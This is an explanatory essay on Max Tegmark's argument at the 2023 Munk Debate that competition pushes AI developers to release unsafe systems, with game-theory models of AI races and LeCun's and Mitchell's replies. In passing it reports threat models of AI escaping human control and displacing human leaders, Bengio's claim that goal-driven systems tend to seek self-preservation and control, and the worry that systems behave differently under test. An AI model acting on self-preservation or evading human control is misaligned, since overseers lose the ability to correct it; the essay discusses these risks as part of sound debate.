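# Max Tegmark's argument at the 2023 Munk Debate that competition pushes developers to deploy unsafe AI

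## The debate and the claim that unsafe AI would not be deployed

The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence took place on 22 June 2023 at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Munk Debates, a Canadian charity that stages debates on major political and social questions, put this motion to four researchers: "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." An existential threat, or existential risk, is a danger of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

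Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Complexity Digest's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the posts they held that summer. Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. Tegmark was a professor at MIT, where he worked on AI and physics. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. Mitchell was a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading computing prize, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. Of the four debaters, only LeCun held a post at a company that built large AI systems.

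Tegmark was also president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI systems. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) put the number of prominent signatories at 1,100, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The organiser's event listing, *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (Munk Debates, 2023), credited Tegmark and Musk with spearheading the letter. LeCun, who opposed Tegmark in the debate, also disagreed with him about the pause. A week before the debate, he told reporters in Paris that keeping AI research "under lock and key" would be a mistake.

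Rudyard Griffiths moderated the debate. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a few minutes for rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements, according to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Von Wendt sided with Bengio and Tegmark and called himself heavily biased, but he judged the debate fair and the moderation professional.

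### The vote

Munk Debates polls its audience before and after each debate, and the side that gains support wins, even if it remains in the minority. In the opening vote, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds.

The voting application failed at the end of the debate. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, which gave no clear majority, and called the result a draw for the time being. He promised to email every ticket buyer a ballot within 24 hours. Munk Debates' results page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), now records a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

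Some reports give different figures. Von Wendt first reported a final vote of 61% for the motion, a swing of 6 points. A reader then commented on his post that the organiser had updated its page to 64% for and 36% against. The 61% was probably a partial count of the emailed ballots. The same reader and Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* both reported the opponents' gain as 4 points, although a fall from 67% to 64% is 3 points. Rounding can account for this. For example, a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% would be shown as 67% to 64%, but the difference of 3.8 points rounds to 4.

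All of these numbers are weak evidence. The organiser did not publish how many people returned the emailed ballot, and those who did may have differed from those who did not. Even if 400 randomly selected people had replied, the sampling error would be between four and five points, more than the whole swing. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but a net figure cannot show that. If 12% of the audience had moved to the opponents and 9% had moved the other way, the swing would still be 3 points, although about a fifth of the audience would have changed sides.

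Tegmark invited the audience to vote yes if they thought the chance of catastrophe was above zero. His opponents called the risk negligible, and a listener could think it was both. The speakers also argued about malicious users, job losses, disinformation and whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate. The three-point shift in the vote is therefore almost no evidence of whether the audience believed LeCun on deployment or Tegmark on competition.

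### What the speakers are on record as saying

A video of the debate is public, and a week after the event the organiser released the audio as a podcast, Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* (2023). The written record is less complete. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* is a machine-made summary of the video, which helps locate roughly where a topic came up but is not evidence of anyone's wording. It calls LeCun "John" at several points, often does not name the speaker, and presents clips from older Munk debates as part of the evening's argument.

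The best printed source for the debaters' own words is a set of four interviews that Griffiths recorded with them before the debate and that The Hub, a Canadian commentary site, published afterwards. The interviews show what each speaker planned to argue, but not how they answered their opponents.

### LeCun's claim

"We won't deploy unsafe AI" is a paraphrase of LeCun, who spoke in the interview about building AI rather than deploying it. He told Griffiths that if it turned out that people could not make such a system safe, "we're just not going to build it". He had used almost the same words at the Paris event the previous week. The remark closest to the paraphrase also comes from Paris. Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reported him as confident that humans, collectively, "are not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems that nobody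 had thoroughly tested.

Building a system is different from deploying it, which means putting it to use, whether by public release or inside the company that built it. Developers can only test what they have built, so a developer who finds a system unsafe has usually built at least a small version of it. Read literally, "not going to build it" would require developers to recognise the danger from a design alone. A more workable reading, which also fits the rest of the interview, is that developers build weak versions, test them, and neither strengthen nor release those that fail.

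LeCun told Griffiths he was "pretty confident" that a way to make AI safe would exist, and he had his own design in mind. The promise not to build is a fallback in case the engineering fails. It has four parts, which rest on different assumptions.

LeCun started from the premise that builders choose what they build. Griffiths had suggested that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, might emerge from research without anyone intending it. LeCun called this a fallacy, saying that people would have to build such a system explicitly and that "we have agency in building it". This assumes that developers know fairly well what abilities a system will have before they train it. Later in the same interview, LeCun slightly weakened that assumption by saying that very large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, have "properties that are somewhat unexpected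 but not entirely surprising". This does not refute him, but it does mean that choosing to train a system is different from choosing its abilities. Developers can decide whether to train a system, but they control its abilities only as far as they can predict them.

He also held that danger would show before it became serious. In his view, no one would switch on a machine one day and find it far beyond human intelligence. Developers would begin with systems considerably less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), turn them off when necessary and gradually make them smarter. In TIME's *Yann LeCun* he compared the alternative to loading a thousand people onto an untested transatlantic jet. This argument assumes more about what developers can know. Tests on a weak system have to be informative about a stronger one, a system has to behave under test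 as it will in use, and each step up in ability has to be small enough that people can survive the first failure and learn from it. Someone also has to take the time to look for problems. LeCun's account is a sensible description of careful development, but whether every developer will be that careful depends on incentives.

His argument about incentives was based on demand. "If they're dangerous, people will not want them," he told Griffiths, so nobody has a reason to build dangerous machines "except if you have bad intentions". This is right for many products, because the customer is the one harmed. An airline whose planes crash, for example, loses its passengers. The argument is weaker where the harm falls mostly on other people. A company that buys a powerful but poorly controlled system gets all the benefit of using it, while any catastrophe would affect the whole world, including rivals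 who declined to buy, so declining protects a company very little. Demand restrains developers only if customers can see the danger and would bear enough of the harm themselves to decide not to buy.

LeCun's own description of the products of 2023 makes it harder to maintain that unsafe AI would not be deployed. In the interview he called the language models then on sale "intrinsically unsafe", and said that scaling them up would not change that. Yet people wanted them. Kahn reported that Mark Zuckerberg, LeCun's chief executive, had just told Meta's staff that the company would put generative AI "into every single one of our products", at a time when investors and the press were complaining that Meta lagged behind its competitors. LeCun's answer is that the models of 2023 were unreliable and hard to steer but too limited to threaten humanity, and he expected better designs to replace them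 within five years. The claim therefore has to mean that developers will withhold AI that is both unsafe and powerful enough for the lack of safety to be catastrophic. That is a reasonable position, but ordinary commercial practice doesn't support it, because companies sell systems that their own scientists consider unsafe.

The last part of the claim is that developers who see the danger will stop. LeCun said "We just stop" and cited nuclear-powered vehicles as a technology that people had abandoned for safety reasons. His "we" treats the research community as a single careful engineer. With ten developers, all ten must decide to stop, which is less likely than a given one of them doing so. Suppose each is 95% likely to hold back a system it believes to be dangerous, and each decides independently. The chance that all ten hold back is then 0.95^10, or about 60%. These numbers are only illustrative,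 and real developers would not decide independently, since a frightening accident or a law could stop them all at once. But something has to make them act together, and LeCun did not say in the interview what that would be.

Even a developer who decides to hold back a system may not be able to. Kahn noted that Meta had tried to restrict its LLaMA language model to selected researchers, but the full model leaked online soon afterwards. LLaMA was not an existential threat, but the leak shows that a developer can lose control over who uses a system once copies exist.

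### Mitchell's different reason for saying no

Mitchell took the same side as LeCun, but her argument did not depend on his claim that unsafe AI would not be deployed. LeCun accepted that machines would surpass people, and in Paris he had said there was "no question" about it, though he thought it was many years off. He therefore had to explain why such machines would not be dangerous. Mitchell denied that they were in prospect. She told Griffiths that current systems have "no agency of their own" and no desires, that they lack the knowledge people gain from having bodies and acting in the world, and that she saw no evidence of AI becoming autonomous enough to take over human affairs in the near future. She would not guess about 500 years from now. Von Wendt compared their positions on AI that slips out of human control, writing that LeCun thinks people will not build unsafe AI and that Mitchell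 thinks AI will remain below human level for a long time.

Tegmark's argument about competition therefore directly challenges LeCun's assumption that developers will stop, but it has little force against Mitchell until she is persuaded that there could be something worth stopping. If anything, she trusted companies less than LeCun did. When Griffiths remarked that corporations were asking for regulation, she replied that they were "sometimes on the other side, lobbying against it". The only route to catastrophe she found plausible was a malicious person using AI, and she trusted institutions to withstand that and governments to regulate AI well.

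### Whether future safety work counts against the risk

LeCun and the other side disagreed partly because he estimated the risk that would remain after safety work, while Tegmark and Bengio estimated the risk before it. LeCun expected engineers to do a great deal of this work, which he called "a difficult, arduous engineering project", and he opposed the motion because he considered the remaining risk negligible. Tegmark and Bengio thought that people had to admit the initial risk if the work was to get done. In his rebuttal, Bengio observed that LeCun's proposals for making AI safe implied a problem that needed fixing.

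The two estimates are compatible, because a person can believe that advanced AI would be very dangerous without years of safety work and quite safe with it. The answer to the motion then depends on how likely that work is to be done. LeCun treated it as a normal part of product engineering. Tegmark thought competition pushed developers to neglect it. "The commercial pressures have just thrown all our wisdom out the window," he told Griffiths before the debate, and he applied the same argument to armies and states.

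## How competition can lead developers to deploy before safety is assured

In 2023 Tegmark argued that competition leads rivals to release AI too early, because a company that waits loses the market and an army that waits loses its lead. He also argued that even obedient AI can push people out of power, because companies, armies and states that keep humans in charge lose to those that do not. The first argument directly contradicts LeCun's claim, but there is better evidence that Tegmark made the second on stage.

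### What Tegmark said, and where

In the interview that The Hub published, Tegmark listed three ways AI could wipe people out. An AI could have badly chosen goals, a malicious person could use an obedient AI, or AI could displace people. He called displacement "the most obvious way" and said that people rarely discussed it. Superhuman AI would outperform people at essentially all intellectual tasks, so companies that kept human workers would lose to companies that replaced them. AI would then replace chief executives, generals and governments too, because companies, armies and countries led by people would lose to those led by AI. People would end up with no control and no economic use.

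Tegmark told much the same story at the debate. Video Highlight's machine-generated summary places it in his opening statement, including the AI generals and AI governments. Von Wendt also listed human disempowerment among the dangers that Tegmark accepted.

The early-release argument is harder to find in the debate itself. In the summary, Tegmark rejects LeCun's plan to make AI safe by gradual refinement, but because he thinks this works only for less powerful technologies. Later a speaker demanded that AI companies prove their systems safe before deployment, as drug companies must. The speaker was probably Tegmark, since he had already given Griffiths the same comparison. Bengio compared AI companies with fossil fuel companies that hid the harm they did for profit. Both remarks imply that companies will be too careless if left alone, but neither explains why a company that wanted to wait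 could not.

Tegmark gave that explanation elsewhere. He told Griffiths that researchers had warned for years against connecting powerful AI to the internet, teaching it to code or teaching it to manipulate people. Companies had done all three, and he blamed "commercial pressures". He had been more specific on Lex Fridman's podcast in April 2023, two months before the debate. According to an unofficial transcript of one clip, *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he said that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both acknowledged great risks and wanted to slow down once AI became frightening, but that Moloch "is forcing them to go a little faster than they're comfortable with".

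Moloch is a name for competition that drives every participant to an outcome they all consider worse than one they could have reached together. This usage comes from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which is linked in the notes to the full Lex Fridman Podcast episode, *The Case for Halting AI Development*. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which took it from the biblical god to whom people sacrificed children. Tegmark's example was social media, where he said no company could adopt a "less creepy" algorithm without losing revenue to its competitors.

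It is unconfirmed whether he used the word at the Munk Debate. It does not appear in Video Highlight's summary, von Wendt's account or *Munk AI debate* (2023), an analysis by Steven Byrnes, another viewer. All three are condensed, so he could have said it in passing.

Three months after the debate, Tegmark told The Guardian that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped in a "race to the bottom", and that "no company can pause alone". This is his clearest statement of the early-release argument, but it is second-hand, and an executive loses nothing by saying he would stop if his rivals did. Developers' disregard for the warnings about coding and the internet is better evidence, because anyone can check it. Still, LeCun could say that developers dropped those precautions because the models of 2023 were too weak to need them.

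### Displacement without an accident

LeCun's claim does not rebut the displacement argument, because that argument does not depend on any system being unsafe. Every AI involved may pass its tests and do what its owner asks, as when a board appoints an AI chief executive that works as intended. The harm comes from many such decisions combined, so a developer testing one system in a sandbox would not find it.

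Tegmark's argument also depends on several other assumptions. AI has to make better decisions than people assisted by AI, which Mitchell doubted, and the advantage has to be large enough to matter. Suppose two companies start out equal, and one grows by 10% a year under AI management while the other grows by 7% under human management. The AI-run company will be twice as large after about 25 years, which leaves a good deal of time to pass laws. If the AI-run company grew by 30% a year instead, this would take less than four years. The argument also assumes that nobody makes human control compulsory for all competitors at once. An AI chief executive would still have human shareholders, who could dismiss it. Tegmark would presumably reply that dismissing it would cost them money, so they would do it less and less. That is plausible, but people may notice and resist a loss of control that happens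 gradually.

### Two labs and one prize

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game theory model for the claim that no company can pause alone. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 10. If both wait until their systems are safe, they split it. If both rush, they also split it. If only one rushes, it takes everything. Each rushed release carries an independent 20% chance of a disaster, and a disaster costs each lab L, no matter which of them caused it. Let L be 10 for now. A lone rusher then expects 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8, while the lab that waited gets no share of the prize and still bears the risk, so it expects −2. If both rush, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, and each expects 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. (A second disaster adds no further cost.)

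| | Lab B waits | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 8 |
| **Lab A rushes** | A gets 8, B gets −2 | A gets 1.4, B gets 1.4 |

If B waits, A gets 8 by rushing and 5 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 1.4 by rushing and −2 by waiting. So A rushes in either case, and B reasons the same way. Neither gains on the other, and each ends up with 1.4 when both could have had 5 by waiting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same result for real companies, which all invest less in safety than they would prefer and keep roughly the same relative positions.

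The labs can rush even when both expect to lose by rushing. At L = 20, each lab expects a payoff of −2.2 if both rush. But a lab would expect −4 if it waited while its rival rushed, and 6 if it rushed alone, so rushing is still better for each.

LeCun's case appears when L is larger. Against a rival that waits, rushing pays only if 10 − 0.2L is more than 5, which means L below 25. Against a rival that rushes, joining in gains a lab half the prize and raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 36%, so it pays only if 0.16L is less than 5, which means L below 31.25. This gives three outcomes:

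- Below 25, each lab rushes whatever the other does.
- Between 25 and 31.25, each does best to copy the other.
- Above 31.25, each waits whatever the other does.

An existential catastrophe would destroy the labs along with everyone else, so L should be far above 31.25. On these numbers, LeCun is right that developers would hold back, even without a law requiring it.

That conclusion depends on the labs knowing the risk. If they believe that a rushed release has a 5% chance of disaster, each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, for any L up to 100. At L = 50, labs that knew the true risk was 20% would both wait, but labs that believed it was 5% would both rush, expecting a payoff of about 0.1 each when their true expected payoff was −13.

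One lab that underestimates the danger can be enough to make others rush. At L = 28, a lab that puts the risk at 5% will rush whatever its rival does, and a better-informed rival then loses less by rushing too (−5.1) than by waiting (−5.6). Tegmark's argument therefore requires only that some developers underestimate the danger and that the rest find their own restraint no longer benefits them much.

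A penalty for rushing can reverse the result. With L back at 10 and the true risk of 20%, a penalty above 3 deters a lab from rushing if its rival waits. A penalty above 3.4 also deters a lab whose rival rushes, so waiting is then better in every case. But the penalty has to apply to both labs, because if it applies only to A, then A waits, B rushes, and A is left with −2.

Customers could impose the penalty instead of a government. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models buyers who may discover that a team skipped its safety precautions, in which case the team earns nothing. If the two labs face this risk, and a rival that was not caught receives the forfeited prize, waiting becomes the better choice in every case once the chance of discovery is above 30%. This is a version of LeCun's argument about demand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)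 notes more generally that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliability can change the incentives.

The example treats the race as a single decision, but real developers make many decisions and watch each other. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies race over a hidden number of rounds. A safe round costs money and moves a company forward by 1 step, while an unsafe round moves it by 1.5. Unsafe play is better in every round because its downside comes only at the end, when the winner risks a setback.

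*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people's choices in such a race depended on what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The players had no company to lose and no public to endanger, so we cannot use the experiment to estimate how often a real lab would compromise on safety. The results support part of Tegmark's account, that a competitor's behaviour changes how much risk people take. They also suggest that one competitor's caution can encourage caution in another, since players who respond to unsafe moves also respond to safe ones.

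### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more general model, with any number of teams and varying degrees of safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a ceiling μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winning team's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

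Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. With n teams, it wins 1 time in n, and in those cases the risk of disaster rises by ε. The expected gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), which falls to zero once μ reaches en.

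With μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving enmity lowers the chance to zero for two teams and 60% for five. Raising μ, the ceiling on skill, also lowers the risk, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk when nobody knows any capabilities, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when every team knows everyone's. A team that can see a rival close behind knows that slightly reducing safety may decide the race, while a team without this information has no particular reason to think so.

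There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge. More teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take safety risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

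These percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first AI decides the whole outcome, that only the winner's safety matters and that each team knows how much risk it is taking. Their model also has no regulators, customers or second attempts. If AI improves in small steps, as LeCun expected, a team that loses one step can catch up at the next, so it has less reason to take risks. The model is most useful for showing which conditions matter, and the most important one when states are racing is enmity.

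### States and the "suicide race"

States compete for a military or strategic lead. A penalty of 3.4 would make the two labs wait, but no government has the authority to impose one on both the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing tends to promote secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

States may also fear defeat for its own sake. Suppose that being beaten leaves a state 15 worse off, on top of the lost prize. In the two-player example with a 20% risk, a state would then keep rushing against a rival that rushes until L reaches 125, up from 31.25. It would still stop rushing against a rival that waits at L = 25. When L is between 25 and 125, each state would wait if it trusted the other to wait, and would rush if it did not.

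Tegmark objected to the comparison with an arms race. In a podcast interview in the spring of 2023, he said that rapidly building AI that is not fully safe "isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race". The winner of an arms race gets a weapon it can use, but a country that wins the race to build AI that nobody can control suffers the same disaster as the loser.

If governments believed this, his prediction that they will race would be hard to defend. If the chance of disaster in the example is 100%, racing against a rival that waits is pointless for any L above 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further. It argues that the usual case for racing, which treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, gets the payoffs wrong because the benefits of winning are smaller than they look, the risks are larger, and racing makes the opponent more likely to race. On this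 view, a state that races is making a mistake, which evidence and argument can correct. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the sensible choice for each state, so preventing it would require enforcement.

Tegmark's two claims are compatible if leaders do not share his estimate of the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, and that even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. Tegmark himself seems to have thought that a change in beliefs could stop the race. He said that countries could slow down if public pressure made them all see that an out-of-control model was bad for everyone. He also told Griffiths he was encouraged that Altman and Hassabis had signed a statement saying AI could cause extinction.

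But this narrows Tegmark's argument, for companies as well as states. He told Fridman he was "very confident" that developers would lose control of human-level AI if they built it very soon as a black box. An executive who agreed would have little reason to hurry, because winning would bring no benefit. The leaders he described have to be worried enough to want a pause but hopeful enough to think winning is worth something. Plenty of people could fit that description in 2023. If the danger became obvious, fewer would, and LeCun's expectation that developers would stop would become more reasonable. Even then, a state convinced that its rival would build the AI anyway would not save anyone by holding back alone.

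The objection is much weaker against displacement. A state that hands its army to obedient AI generals gains an advantage, at least at first, and may keep gaining at every step until its people no longer make the decisions. Even if its leaders foresaw this outcome, they might find no single step at which refusing was in the state's interest.

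## How LeCun and Mitchell answered

Neither LeCun nor Mitchell is on record as replying directly to Tegmark's early-release argument, perhaps because he barely made it on stage. Some of their other replies still bear on it. If LeCun was right about how engineers make machines safe, or about what customers will buy, then competition does less harm than Tegmark feared. The displacement argument did get a direct answer on stage. Their main replies were these:

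| Reply | Setting | Tegmark's argument that it meets |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: developers will build AI up in steps, as with turbojets | Interview and stage | Early release, in part |
| LeCun: objective-driven AI will be controllable | Stage and later interviews | Early release, if developers adopt the design |
| LeCun: dangerous products have no buyers | Interview only | Early release |
| LeCun: well-meaning people will have stronger AI | Interview and stage | Neither (it answers malicious use) |
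| Mitchell, probably: adopters may not outperform the rest | Stage | Displacement |
| Mitchell, probably: people kept their agency through earlier technologies | Stage | Displacement |
| Mitchell: AI will not soon be autonomous enough to take over | Interview, and partly on stage | Displacement |
| Mitchell: a complex society withstands sudden shocks | Interview and stage | Neither directly |

Von Wendt attributed the point about stronger AI to LeCun, and another viewer, in *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), credited LeCun with the plan to start from mouse-level systems. The remarks about adoption and agency appear only in Video Highlight's summary, which doesn't name the speaker. Mitchell is the more likely source, because Griffiths had asked her about the same scenario before the debate and she had rejected it.

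### Building up from a mouse

LeCun told Griffiths in The Hub's interview that asking how to make human-level AI safe in 2023 was like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930, before anyone had built one. On stage, he answered Tegmark's claim that gradual refinement works only for less powerful technologies by saying that his step-by-step plan would start with AI about as intelligent as a mouse, with safety measures and checks before each step up. This disagreement is about engineering and would exist even if the world had only one AI developer.

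With two developers, speed matters as well. Suppose ten steps separate a mouse-level system from a human-level one, and each takes six months to build and three months to test. A developer that tests every step needs 90 months. A rival that tests nothing needs 60, and by then the careful developer has finished only six steps. The first human-level system is therefore untested, and the careful developer's tests did nothing to make it safer. The careful developer would have needed a head start of more than 30 months to get there first.

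One good reply, which LeCun is not on record as making, is that skipping a test saves time only if the next step works without it. In the example, the rival loses its lead if repairing undetected flaws takes more than three months per step. The commentator in *Munk Debate on AI* defended LeCun's approach along similar lines, citing Sam Altman's remark that safety and capabilities "are not these two separate things". The reply is plausible for flaws that make a product unreliable, since engineers have to fix those anyway, but less plausible for flaws that cause failures only in rare situations, because these don't slow the rival down until they do damage.

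Aviation also has regulators, who hold every manufacturer to the same tests. Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic raised this with LeCun in July 2025, in a conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). LeCun replied that aviation and AI were "pretty much the same". He said that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance already needed testing and government approval, and that chatbots did not because the risk of major harm from them was small. He may have been right about the chatbots of 2025, but the turbojet comparison answers Tegmark only where every competitor has to pass the same tests, and by LeCun's account chatbot makers were not required to pass any.

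In the same conversation, LeCun said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to people as one's next jetliner was to blow up. People accept that risk because a crash kills only those on or near one aircraft. If any crash could kill everyone, a passenger would have to worry about every flight in the world, including those of the most careless airline.

### Objective-driven AI and the bet on language models

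LeCun did not expect developers to make today's language models safe in this way. He wanted to replace them with objective-driven AI, in which a system acts only to satisfy built-in objectives and safety constraints. He told Thompson that such a system uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then searches for a sequence of actions that achieves its objective without breaking its guardrails. LeCun proposed learning this model with an architecture called JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of what will happen in a video and ignores unpredictable details. A language model, by contrast, produces one token (roughly, a word) at a time, and its objective comes from the user's prompt, which LeCun called "a very weak specification".

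LeCun acknowledged to Griffiths in June 2023 that he and his colleagues had not built the design and did not know if it worked. Two years later he said that choosing objectives and guardrails that would prevent dangerous behaviour was "not a solved problem", though he thought it feasible. Bengio considered this the hard part. He told Griffiths that a system given almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself and control its surroundings, and that people find it very hard to specify what they intend.

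Even if the design works, competing companies may weaken it. A guardrail rules out some plans, so the best permitted plan can never score higher on the system's objective than the best plan overall. Suppose an AI manager could earn a company $12 million without a certain guardrail and $10 million with it. The company could earn up to $2 million more with a looser version, so it has a reason to ask for one, and a developer who refuses may lose the sale to one who agrees. Control over the AI doesn't prevent displacement either. LeCun expected everyone to become the boss of a team of superintelligent assistants, but if waiting for the boss's approval slows the team down, companies have a reason to stop asking for it. He also argued that machines would not want to dominate, but Tegmark's displacement argument requires only that their owners want to beat competitors.

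LeCun's design also has to replace the one that companies already sell. In June 2023 he bet that autoregressive language models, which generate each token from the ones before it, would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable systems that could reason and plan. The bet runs until June 2028, and so far it is going badly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two of the strongest models of November 2026, and Anthropic still charges customers by the token. In 30 hours, the models had turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot reason or plan. LeCun had objected that they use the same computation on every token, however hard the question, but a model can use more on a hard question by writing out more intermediate steps.

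LeCun had moderated his position by July 2025. He told Thompson that language models were useful and would keep a role in turning thoughts into language, but were a dead end as a route to human-level AI. He thought it would take at least five years just to get onto a good path to that.

The bet matters for Tegmark's argument because LeCun had called language models "intrinsically unsafe", and his assurances were about a different design that the leading companies did not adopt. Those companies grew rich by scaling up language models. A company that had switched to an unproven architecture in 2023 would have given up years of sales. This fits Tegmark's account of commercial pressure, although it does not show that the pressure leads to catastrophe. LeCun pointed out in 2025 that people had been using language models for years and "the world has not ended".

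### What buyers would refuse

LeCun said in the interview that people will not want dangerous machines, and no account of the debate reports that he repeated this on stage. It is still his closest reply to the early-release argument, because companies compete for customers, and if customers reject unsafe products, competition makes AI safer.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who commented on von Wendt's post, thought this ignored basic economics. Safety from existential risk is a common good, he wrote, so companies will undersupply it. The gap between a buyer's interest and everyone else's can be enormous. Suppose a company worth $1 billion can earn an extra $1 million a year from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and that the catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 million a year. The expected cost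 to the company, even if the catastrophe destroyed it, is $1,000. A fully informed company would buy the system, although the expected harm is 100 times its gain. (Its owners might die too, but many people accept a much larger risk by driving to work.)

Liability for harm to third parties would give buyers more reason to refuse such a system. But no company could pay for a $100 trillion catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter companies in proportion to the damage.

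### Stronger AI for well-meaning people

On malicious use, LeCun argued that good people outnumber bad ones and are better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. He gave the example of social networks using AI to take down hate speech and terrorist propaganda.

A social network can miss 1% of such posts and still do a useful job, but missing a single attack with a weapon of mass destruction could be a disaster. If defenders stop 99% of attacks and face 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. Steven Byrnes raised a different objection, that good people cannot defend anyone with powerful, well-behaved AI if nobody knows how to build it. More money and engineers would help only once someone had solved that technical problem.

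The reply also misses Tegmark's argument about competition, which doesn't require anyone to mean harm. If anything, the reply strengthens the pressure he described, because people who believe safety depends on staying ahead of bad actors have a reason to hurry.

LeCun used similar reasoning when Thompson asked whether openly released models were helping China. He said that closing off research would slow the West down without stopping its rivals, which was "a bit like shooting yourself in the foot". He thought the way to lead was to be the quickest to pick up innovations and bring them to market. LeCun was defending open research and did not support careless releases, but Tegmark's executives gave much the same reason for not pausing alone.

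LeCun worried more about too little competition than too much. He thought the biggest danger, at least in the short term, was that a handful of companies in the United States or China would control the AI assistants through which people get all their information. Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand* reports that he raised a similar fear at another panel, where he also repeated the turbojet comparison. Open models would reduce that danger, but they also let more developers join the AI race, which usually raises the risk of disaster in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

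### Whether adopters pull ahead

When the onstage discussion turned to the loss of human agency, a speaker, probably Mitchell, said it was unclear whether companies and people who adopted AI would outperform those who did not. The displacement argument depends on adopters outperforming the others.

McKinsey's latest business survey offers some support for her doubt. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, reported answers collected from 1,719 people in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 37% said it had affected operating profit at all, about the same share as in 2025. About 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

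So adopting AI does not guarantee a gain. But the 37% figure does not measure whether adopters are beating non-adopters, because it comes from people's estimates of AI's effect on their own organisations. Competition can also hide an advantage. Suppose every company in an industry makes a product for $100 and sells it for $110. AI then cuts the cost to $90, and competition lowers the price to $100. Every adopter still earns $10 per item and can truthfully report no effect on profit, while a company that refused AI now earns nothing. Mitchell and Tegmark would both expect flat profits, so to tell which of them is right, one would need to know whether companies without AI are losing customers.

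Other results in the survey are similarly mixed. The most successful adopters had redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines, which fits Tegmark's idea that those who hand over more to AI do better. But they also had committed human leaders, and the survey included no question about whether an AI chief executive would have done better. AI has also replaced workers more slowly than respondents expected. In 2025, 32% predicted that AI would shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, about double the share who reported a reduction in 2026.

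### Agency and autonomy

The speaker who doubted the benefits of adoption apparently also argued that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their agency. Another speaker, probably Tegmark, replied that people had moved to mental work when industrial machines outdid their muscles, but that superhuman AI would outdo both their muscles and their brains.

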